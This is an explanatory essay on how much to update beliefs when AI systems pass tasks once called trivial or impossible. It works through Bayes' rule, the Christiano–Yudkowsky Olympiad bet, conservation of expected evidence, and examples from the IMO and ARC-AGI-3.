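# How much to update when AI passes tasks that experts called trivial or impossible

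## Expectations, evidence and what a pass can tell us

A pass is a documented case of an AI system succeeding at a stated task or reaching a stated score. An update is a change in the probability someone gives to a claim because of new evidence. Probability theory determines exactly how much someone should update on a pass, provided they can say what they expected beforehand. Most people never wrote their expectations down, so the records of the few who did are especially useful.

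### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability someone gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is their prior, and the probability they give it afterwards is their posterior. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% means odds of 1, 75% means odds of 3 and 20% means odds of 1/4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

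posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has found a much better way of training its models. They think a certain test score has a 60% chance if this claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If the score then appears, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1/4 to 3/4 and the probability rises from 20% to about 43%. If they had thought the score 60% likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and they should have stayed at 20%, however impressive the score looked.

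The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) also gives a more general version for comparing any two hypotheses. The ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of the outcome under each hypothesis. This version suits comparing two forecasters because it does not require either to be right.

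According to the same article, scientists often design experiments so that everybody can agree on the likelihoods, for example by using known frequencies. Any remaining dispute is then about priors. Nobody has such frequencies for a task that no machine has yet done, so the likelihoods are a matter of judgement, and two careful people may disagree about them as well as about the priors.

Many pieces of evidence are easier to combine by adding than by multiplying, so statisticians take logarithms of likelihood ratios. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, describes how Alan Turing did this in his wartime codebreaking, where Good was his statistical assistant. Turing called his unit the ban, after Banbury, the town where the scoring sheets were printed, and mostly used a tenth of it, the deciban. The unit for base-2 logarithms is the bit. One bit of evidence is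 a likelihood ratio of two, which doubles the odds of a claim, and two bits quadruple them. Good thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that a person could feel directly. A bit is roughly three decibans, so it is noticeable but small.

### Two forecasts of Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which pre-university students attempt six hard problems worth 42 points in total. About 8% of contestants win gold. The contest became a favourite target for AI developers and the subject of an unusually well-documented disagreement.

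Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work on the risks of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to grow in value gradually, across a large industry. Yudkowsky thought a decisive system might come from a prototype with no commercially important forerunner. In a discussion in November 2021, they struggled to find a near-term question on which their predictions differed, until they came to automated theorem proving. Christiano put the chance of AI success at the Olympiad at about 1% by 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. A commenter pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was about 8%. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was "at least 16%", and that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher.

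Christiano reviewed past contests, found that he had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold, and raised his probability. In February 2022, Christiano (2022) set out the final positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put his own probability at "<8%" and Yudkowsky's at ">16%" that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Separately, Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6. A silver or bronze medal would not settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky's figure covered only technical capability, because he did not want to forecast whether a developer would publish its model, as one existing AI challenge required.

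Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced on 21 July, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that Google DeepMind's system had reached the gold standard with 35 points, solving five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The year before, DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard with 28 points, but they needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the 2025 solutions and confirmed that they were complete and correct, but did not examine the system or the process that produced them.

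OpenAI had announced its own gold-level result shortly before. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Both companies' systems solved the same five problems, but neither solved problem 6, which was the hardest that year under Christiano's rule. There was some initial doubt about whether the results met the bet's terms, but the prediction market on the bet eventually resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

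### Why the result was worth about one bit

Taking the two forecasts as 8% and 16% flat, as Christiano did after writing to Yudkowsky, the arithmetic is short.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Evidence | Equal weights become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit | 67% Yudkowsky, 33% Christiano |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 1.1 for Christiano | about 1/8 bit | 52% Christiano, 48% Yudkowsky |

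The gold medal was a large surprise both for Christiano, who gave it a probability of 8%, and for Yudkowsky, whose own number implied that it would probably not happen. This is why it counts for much less than many people feel an event with a prior of 8% should. Surprise can be measured in bits, the number of times certainty must be halved to reach the stated probability. The surprise was about 3.6 bits for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky, a difference of one bit. Forecasts of 0.8% and 1.6%, or of one third and two thirds, would have given the same difference.

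Those pairs would have scored very differently, though, if the event had not happened. A forecaster who said two thirds against a rival's one third would have lost one bit. Yudkowsky stood to lose an eighth of a bit, which is less than half a deciban and so, by Good's estimate, too little to notice. Christiano saw this and invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for a win. The most anyone could have gained on Christiano was a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 bits, by being certain of gold.

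The surprise Yudkowsky and Christiano shared matters once a more optimistic forecaster joins the comparison. One commenter under Christiano's post put the chance at 30%, based on little more than intuition. If the three forecasters start with a third of the weight each, then after the gold medal the commenter has 56%, Yudkowsky 30% and Christiano 15%. Yudkowsky's share falls slightly even though he won the bet, because his forecast was lower than the average of the three. The result therefore favours him only relative to Christiano.

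A correct forecast is also limited evidence for the worldview behind it. Christiano first wrote that someone who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won. Another commenter objected that this was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said the bet was between two people each thinking for a few hours, whereas we want to know whose model of AI is right. The objection seems correct, because the one bit comes from the ratio between the two men's probabilities, and it applies to their worldviews only to the extent that each worldview implied its probability. If someone who shared Christiano's general outlook could just as easily have said 16%, the gold medal is only weak evidence for one outlook over the other.

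Christiano wrote down how much a win would change his views on larger questions. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. In terms of odds, these changes are likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. By his own estimates, then, an event that he thought would probably not happen within the period would give him one bit of evidence, or slightly more, on each of the questions he cared about most.

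### What "trivial" and "impossible" can mean

Most people don't give percentages. They say that a task is trivial, or that it is impossible for a machine, so anyone applying Bayes' rule has to work out what probability they had in mind.

An expert who calls a task "trivial" may mean that it is easy for people. Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad was easy by Olympiad standards. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, rated its difficulty at 5 and problem 6's at 50. Yet Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that no publicly available model solved problem 1 in an independent test. A human contestant needs one geometric insight, which Chen's solution states in a sentence. The experimental systems from Google and OpenAI reached the same result through paragraphs of algebra. How easy a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how likely a machine is to pass it.

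The word may also mean that informed observers already expected the machine to pass. This meaning fits directly into Bayes' rule and is the one behind Epoch AI's title. By May 2025, Google's system had solved a problem from the American national olympiad that Chen rated at 30. The five problems that the systems solved in July were rated between 5 and 25. Epoch AI argued that, to someone who knew this, the medal showed better reliability but no new ability, since the models had one attempt at each proof and left no logical gaps. If one observer had put the chance of gold at 70% on the eve of the contest and another at 80%, the result would have given only a fifth of a bit of evidence in favor of the second forecast over the first.

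That does not contradict the full bit of evidence between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts, which were more than three years old. Much of the relevant news had come out in the meantime, which is why an expectation needs a date as well as a number. In 2024, for instance, after a system had solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, a commenter on Christiano's post wrote that Yudkowsky seemed on track to win.

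A third use of "trivial" comes after the result, when people play down what the machine has done. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote that the models "just got a good grade on a single test". Riehl pointed out that such models often generate many solutions and submit the best, and that Olympiad problems are unlike research problems, which can take years. Riehl also granted that the models' reasoning was improving rather dramatically. The points about what the contest measures are fair, but they were as true before the contest as after it, and they don't show whether Riehl had expected a pass. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* set out before the contest which results would be informative and which would merely generate hype, so readers could check Epoch AI's later verdict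 against it.

"Impossible" can mean that no machine will ever do a task, or only that none will do it soon, and people easily confuse the two. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano wrote of having a "this is impossible" reaction to most years' Olympiad papers, but he clearly meant "not soon", because in the same exchange he gave AI a chance of a few per cent within four years.

"Never" and "not soon" call for different updates under Bayes' rule. A person who says "never" and means it gives the pass a probability of zero. If they are certain of that view, their prior odds on every alternative are zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. The pass refutes their view, and they have to find the fault in the argument that led them to it. "Not soon" is a spread of probability over future dates. An early pass shifts the spread, and may shift expectations for similar tasks, but it need not change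 any belief about what machines can do in principle.

### Where people recorded their expectations

Christiano and Yudkowsky are only two people. Four larger sources hold dated forecasts of AI progress, and they drew on quite different crowds.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 participants to forecast threats to humanity and to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were domain experts, chosen for professional knowledge of the subject, and others were superforecasters, chosen for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics. Participants also forecast when AI would win Olympiad gold, and both groups thought a win by mid-2025 unlikely.

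The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 as a monthly survey planned to run for three years. The respondents are over 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, people working in AI policy and staff of AI companies), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to represent the United States population.

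Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast, and the site combines the individual forecasts into a community figure that changes as people revise theirs. Forecasters choose which questions to answer, so the group behind one figure may differ considerably from the group behind another.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience, runs a yearly survey in which people forecast the coming year's benchmark scores and some real-world effects, such as company revenues. The 2025 edition had 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. They also tended to expect fast progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines would outperform human workers at every task, and do so more cheaply,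 so a result that astonished an XPT superforecaster might have been close to what a typical AI Digest respondent expected.

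## Conservation of expected evidence

Before an AI system takes a test, an observer can work out what they would believe after each possible result. Conservation of expected evidence is the theorem that the average of these posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, equals the prior. Yudkowsky, who took one side of the Olympiad bet, named the theorem in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It is a special case of the law of total expectation, and its proof takes only a few lines. The theorem does not rule out beliefs that drift in a predictable direction, though people often misremember it as doing so.

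### The theorem and a worked example

Write H for the claim, E for a pass, and P(H|E) for the probability of H given a pass. If H is true, the system either passes or fails, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives the theorem:

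P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The prior equals the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result. If a test has many possible scores, the average has one term for each score and still equals the prior.

Suppose again that a laboratory may have found a much better way of training its models, this time with a prior of 30%. The laboratory has a 60% chance of reaching a certain test score if it has found the method and a 20% chance if not. Imagine 100 laboratories in this position. Of the 30 that have the method, 18 reach the score, and of the 70 that don't, 14 do. So 18 of the 32 laboratories that pass, or 56%, have the method, compared with 12 of the 68 that fail, or 18%.

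| Result | Probability | Posterior | Change from 30% | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 32% | 56.25% | +26.25 points | +8.4 |
| Failure | 68% | 17.65% | −12.35 points | −8.4 |

A failure is about twice as likely as a pass and shifts the observer's belief about half as far in the opposite direction, so the expected changes cancel. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives this as an equation: the change after a pass times the probability of a pass equals the negative of the change after a failure times the probability of a failure.

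### If a pass counts for a claim, a failure counts against it

Because the changes cancel, a result can support a claim only if another possible result would have weakened it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, because they said witches try to appear virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison against her. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only one branch of the argument, and Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

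People make the accusers' mistake when they take every pass as a sign that AI will soon match humans and blame every failure on a badly designed test. They also make it when they take every failure as proof of a deep limit and every pass as proof that the test was too easy. A result can be evidence for a claim only if the opposite result would be evidence against it.

But the failure may count for very little. Christiano gave Olympiad gold an 8% chance and estimated how much a gold medal would change his views. If we take those numbers at face value, the theorem implies that four years without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 23.7%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28.3%.

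When someone instead expects a pass, a failure should change their view much more than a pass. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a model can reason reliably about simple physical situations, and thinks it has a 99% chance of passing an easy test if it can and a 50% chance if it can't. A pass raises their 90% to about 95%. A failure, which they think has a 6% chance, lowers it to 15%.

An observer who doesn't hear about a pass may hear nothing at all, rather than hear about a failure. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), Abram Demski points out that the theorem balances making an observation against not making it, so good evidence for a claim requires only "the possibility of silence". This matters for AI because developers choose which results to announce. Suppose that the laboratory in the worked example tries the test only half the time, whether or not it has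 the new method, and announces only passes. An announcement still raises the observer's probability that it has the method from 30% to 56%, because the likelihood ratio is still 3. Silence lowers that probability from 30% to 25%, a smaller fall than after a known failure, because the laboratory may never have tried the test.

### Results that people already expect

When a new AI model impresses people, some become much more worried that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that the added worry makes sense if the model was better than they expected, or if they learned something else new. But if they already expected a model that good, most of the worry should have come earlier.

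Carlsmith's example was GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Suppose someone is 80% confident that it will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability of catastrophe today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Many people would instead say 10%, because they go by how they feel now, before they have seen an alarming model. Even someone who tries to imagine the model may guess too low, perhaps 20% if it is scary smart, which brings today's figure to 18%. If the model then turns out scary smart and they jump to 50%, their earlier numbers were inconsistent with their later reaction. They could also lose money this way. Based on their 20% estimate, they would agree in advance that, if the model turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. Once it does, they think the ticket is worth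 $50.

Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These estimates implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

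The theorem also limits how likely people should think it is that they will ever become much more confident. Someone whose probability is now 5% should think there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 50%. The average of their later probabilities has to be 5%, and a 10% chance of reaching 50% would already make it 5% even if the probability fell to zero in every other case. In general, as Carlsmith notes, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. A forecaster who put Olympiad gold at 8% should have thought it at most 16% likely that they would ever reach 50%.

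The limit is severe for very small probabilities. Carlsmith applied it to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the risk of AI catastrophe was about one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. If they also think a very impressive GPT-6 is more likely than not, seeing it can at most double their estimate. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

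These limits apply only to estimates that someone has thought through. Carlsmith warns against keeping a new estimate low just to be consistent with an old one that may have been careless. By the rule above, he should have given his 2021 estimate of 5% less than a 50% chance of ever doubling. It doubled soon afterwards, and he thinks it may be best to say that the 5% was simply wrong.

### Martingales and deadlines

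When someone updates by Bayes' rule over months or years, the theorem applies at every step. Their probabilities therefore form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the present value. This constrains only the average of the next value, so the direction of the next change can still be almost certain. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. The reader is 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. This doesn't justify raising it now, because the 99% chance of a one-point rise is balanced by the 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

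Forecasts with a deadline behave like this for long stretches. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, in each month of the coming year, there is a 5% chance that an AI system will solve a certain problem if none has yet done so. Without other news, their probability that an AI system will solve it by the end of the year should change as follows.

| Months passed without a solution | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
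|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a solution by year-end | 46% | 37% | 26% | 14% | 5% | 0% |

In the first month there is a 95% chance that the forecast falls by 2.8 points and a 5% chance that it jumps by 54, to certainty. Weighted by probability, the fall and the jump are each 2.7 points, so the expected change is zero. A forecaster who anticipated the decline by going straight to zero would be wrong in about 46 cases out of 100. If they are also unsure of the monthly rate, the forecast should fall faster, because each month without the event is evidence that the rate is low.

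On real questions, news of progress often raises a forecast while the approaching deadline lowers it. Each Olympiad without a gold medal left fewer chances before the end of 2025, but the geometry results and the silver-standard score of 2024 made success at those remaining look more likely. A forecast could reasonably have risen even while the event didn't happen.

Drift also appears when people look back at a claim that turned out to be true. In *The Principle of Predicted Improvement* (2019), Ronny Fernandez discusses A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why people should gather evidence if they don't expect it to change their confidence in any given hypothesis. I. J. Good had answered that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Fernandez wanted an answer that did not depend on decisions. He conjectured, and Mark Sellke proved, that people expect any relevant observation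 to raise, on average, the probability they give to whichever hypothesis is true.

The worked example shows how this fits with the theorem. If the laboratory has the new method, the observer will on average end at 41%, and if it doesn't, at 25%. The observer doesn't know which is the case, so they expect to end at the average of the two figures weighted by the 30% prior, which is also 30%. But in both cases they move towards the truth on average, and the probability they can expect to give the true answer rises from 58% to about 64%.

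A comment on Fernandez's post calculates the drift for a simple case, in which a belief moves up or down by one percentage point with equal probability until it reaches 0% or 100%. Given that it ends at 100%, the chance that the next step from n% is upward is (n+1)/(2n). This is 55% at n = 10 and 100% at n = 1. So someone who looks back only at things that happened will find that forecasts tended to climb, even if every forecaster reasoned perfectly.

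### The dispute over steady drift

Yudkowsky's original article explains that the rule concerns averages, with a likely small change in one direction balancing an unlikely large change in the other. Shorter versions tend to leave this out. The Alignment Forum page describes the balance correctly, but then advises readers who can anticipate moving in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now". Carlsmith mentions a slogan that sane people don't update predictably, and a tweet telling people to "just update all the way, bro". He thinks a reader who is 95% confident of an election result, and growing more confident, could take such advice to mean that they should go straight to 100%.

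*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a counterexample about AI. Suppose someone believes that either AI will cause a catastrophe, or somebody will first solve the problem of making it safe, at an unpredictable time. The theorem requires each month without a solution to make them slightly more pessimistic, because a convincing solution would make them much less so. The post allows that a sudden, large update is sometimes right. If someone is calm because they believe in one specific obstacle to dangerous AI, and that obstacle turns out not to exist, they should update all at once.

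Yudkowsky himself later seemed to contradict the theorem. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticises attempts to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive based on the computation used by brains or by evolution. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who learned how brains and AI systems actually use computation would see that the comparison was useless, so people should be able to foresee that change of mind before learning the details. He described realising afterwards that "learning almost any specific fact would move my opinions in that same direction".

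*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) works through the apparent conflict. If nearly every fact a person might learn would raise their probability, their present probability is below the average of their possible posteriors. That violates the theorem, so they have made a mistake and should raise it now. One reply to the post gave the example of people who plan a project as if nothing will go wrong, though they would admit that some setback is likely. Each setback then makes them extend the schedule, which they could have allowed for at the start. Another reply added that the prior may be fine if the few remaining facts would move the person a long way in the opposite direction. Both replies seem right, and together they suggest that before acting on a predicted drift, people should ask what rare news would reverse it, and how far.

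The forecast Yudkowsky attacked has since changed in the direction he expected. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a detailed model based on biological comparisons, which put AGI around the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved hers to 2040 by 2022. The model mainly underestimated how fast researchers would make training more efficient. Together with a smaller error on computing power, this led it to forecast that the effective computation behind AI would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Cotra had said that training efficiency was the part of the model she had studied least. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come sooner because either existing methods would pay off early or someone would find better ones, and according to the article he was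 right about the first. This is only weak evidence that the change was foreseeable. Cotra had lowered the efficiency estimate for stated reasons and noted that other people might raise it, so someone reading the model in 2020 could have expected an error without knowing its direction.

Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that people who think a claim is probably true should usually expect to become more confident in it, because the evidence will probably favour the truth. So someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to worry less over time, and it is a warning sign if they keep worrying more.

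Carlsmith credits an exception to the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Their risk of death is now 8%, and they should be 80% confident that it will soon rise to 10%, even though they think they will survive. People who think AGI is likely and catastrophe unlikely may be in the same position, if they can learn that AGI is coming before they learn whether it is dangerous. But the risk in the boat example rises by only two percentage points. If the person's estimate jumps to 50% when they pass the one-mile mark without seeing the sign, they must have learned something else, or their 8% was wrong.

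It is hard to tell from outside which kind of drift someone is showing. A reply to *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* adds that they may be counting the same evidence repeatedly. If they keep hearing that another person believes a claim, and all those people rely on one technical result, they may update a little each time and end up updating too far. They should then move back, and extrapolating the trend would make the error worse.

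It is just as hard to judge a forecaster who reached a view before the crowd did. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 80% on each of 20 questions, and 16 of the events happen. A rival gives 97% on all 20. On those 16 questions, the crowd eventually moves towards the rival's forecast, so the rival seems to have been ahead of everyone. But the rival's four misses outweigh the 16 hits, and the likelihood ratio over all 20 questions is about 90 to 1 in favour of the crowd's 80% forecasts.

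### How much movement to expect

If a person starts at probability p and eventually learns the answer, the theorem fixes the expected sum of their squared changes at p(1 − p), though not the path their belief takes. Thomas Kwa uses this in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* to argue that small updates should be common. Starting from 50%, the expected sum is 0.25. A change of one percentage point contributes 0.0001, so a belief that moves only in such steps needs 2,500 of them on average, or four to five a week if they are spread evenly over ten years.

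The arithmetic is right, but commenters pointed out that the number of changes depends heavily on the size of the steps. Steps of ten points would require only 25 changes. Starting from 1%, a forecast takes 99 one-point steps on average, but half the time it reaches zero on the first step, and a few very long sequences account for the high average. One commenter, Lawrence, supposed that a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over ten years, with no warning. The forecast would then move by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and the expected number of weeks with a change above one point would be only 0.5 over the whole decade. Another commenter objected that Kwa had chosen one kind of martingale arbitrarily.

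Kwa and Lawrence then agreed on a joint statement. Some reasonable models imply changes of at least one point in most weeks, and others don't. In practice, superforecasters make many small changes, and their forecasts get worse if someone rounds these off into fewer, larger ones. Neither Kwa nor Lawrence recommends making a weekly change for its own sake. Kwa thinks there is enough AI news for frequent small updates, while Lawrence is less sure that this holds for most people.

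In the worked example, this total is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The test result contributes about 0.032 of it on average, so the observer should expect one result to supply about 15% of the movement from their present uncertainty to knowing the answer. Over many resolved questions, forecasts that move much more than the total allows are a sign of overreaction.

### Trusting a future self

The theorem concerns what a person would believe if they updated correctly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle in 1984, about what they will actually believe. His principle of reflection can be written:

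P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

Someone who learned today that they will be 70% confident in a claim next year should be 70% confident now. If they don't know their future confidence, their present confidence should equal the confidence they expect to have on average. Van Fraassen defended this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person but together guarantee a loss. Carlsmith's catastrophe ticket works similarly.

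Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects the counterexamples to Reflection. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take the drug has no reason to believe now that they can fly. William Talbott described a person eating spaghetti who will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti for one dinner in ten. Under Reflection, they should be 10% confident that they are eating spaghetti, even with the plate in front of them. Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' cases to Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amended the principle to deal with lost information, so that people should believe what they expect their later self would believe if that self also had the evidence they have now.

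Briggs's version requires people to follow reflection when they are certain that they will update by the rules of probability and on true evidence. Briggs proves that, under these idealised conditions, reflection follows from the ordinary laws of probability. For everyone else, Briggs subtracts the expected error from their future confidence. Suppose a person is 90% sure that a magician friend knows how a fair coin landed, and knows that the friend will convince them completely, even if he is guessing. If they learn that they will end up certain of heads, they should now be 95% confident of heads, because even a guess is right half the time.

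This correction is useful for AI demonstrations. A person who expects to give some claim a 50% probability after a polished demonstration, but thinks such events raise their estimates by 15 points too much, should treat that future 50% as 35%. Carlsmith makes a similar correction for a nervous flyer, who shouldn't raise their current estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will be frightened on the plane. On AI, though, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more.

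Briggs describes a scientist in a small town who has strong evidence for a discovery but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs, with good reason, within three months. Briggs does not treat this case as an exception. A scientist who expects to respond soundly to sound evidence, and to end up doubting the discovery, should start doubting it now. The same reasoning applies to someone who is excited by an announced AI breakthrough but has seen most earlier announcements prove less significant when examined.

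### What the theorem cannot supply

Anyone who applies Bayes' rule satisfies the theorem, whatever prior and likelihoods they start with. Even someone who gives a claim zero probability satisfies it, because they never update. The theorem can show that a person's probabilities conflict with each other, but not which one is wrong.

Two hypothetical observers of the laboratory's test both start with a 30% probability that it has the new method, and both think a laboratory with the method has a 60% chance of reaching the score. The first thinks an ordinary laboratory has a 20% chance, and the second thinks 50%. After a pass, the first is at 56% and the second at 34%. After a failure, they are at 18% and about 26%. Each observer's two posteriors average exactly 30% when weighted by the chances that observer gave to a pass and a failure. To settle their disagreement, they would have to find out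 how often ordinary laboratories reach that score.

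## Tasks that were thought trivial

Suppose a capable system passes an easy task 99% of the time and an incapable one passes it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90 for a pass, which multiplies the odds that a system is capable by 1.1, and 0.01/0.10 for a failure, which divides those odds by 10. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the system is capable moves to 52% after a pass and to 9% after a failure. About 24 passes would offset one failure, but only if the tasks differed enough for each pass to count as separate evidence.

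The failure is informative mainly because a capable system fails only 1% of the time. If it failed 5% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes misread the instructions, a failure would only halve the odds that the system is capable. Teachers have a good idea of this failure rate for people, since almost every adult who can do arithmetic adds two and two correctly. For machines, observers mostly have to guess the rate, and many do so from how easy the task is for a person.

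### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic reason to doubt that tasks easy for people are also easy for computers. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large, efficient parts of the brain for it, so people do these things without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not yet very good at it and find it hard.

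Many people now use "Moravec's paradox" for anything that is easy for people and hard for machines, including puzzles that involve no movement and hardly any perception. Moravec's evolutionary explanation does not obviously cover those puzzles, but their difficulty also differs between people and machines. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on one family of visual puzzles, describes a study in which 316 people made over 1,700 attempts at 400 of the puzzles. The puzzles that were hard for people were not especially likely to be hard for AI systems.

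A system that does well on tasks people find hard and fails tasks they find easy may be relying on surface features rather than abstract reasoning. The survey treats this as the only explanation, but a system that reasoned well in an unfamiliar way would also have trouble with different puzzles than people do. A system that received each puzzle as a table of numbers while people saw a picture might too. If difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated, an observer can't assume that a capable machine would pass a puzzle people find easy 99% of the time.

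### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

These puzzles belong to the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The latest version consists of simple games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help, and they contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

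The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of the benchmark's games, while leading AI models scored below 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. The models' score depends on how many actions they took as well as which levels they finished, so it isn't the share of games they solved. For each level, the foundation divides a typical successful person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.5%, the best result in March.

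| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, and the September scores come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for both setups.

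*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cited preview results of 0% for leading models and 100% for people, and concluded that current approaches had "fundamental limitations". How much the later scores should change that conclusion depends on whether it was about the models of the time or every system built in a similar way.

The March score was good evidence about the March models, and a different model's success in September does not change that. But the failures had more than one cause. With a harness (the software around a model that controls its tools and memory) that researchers had built by hand for these games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

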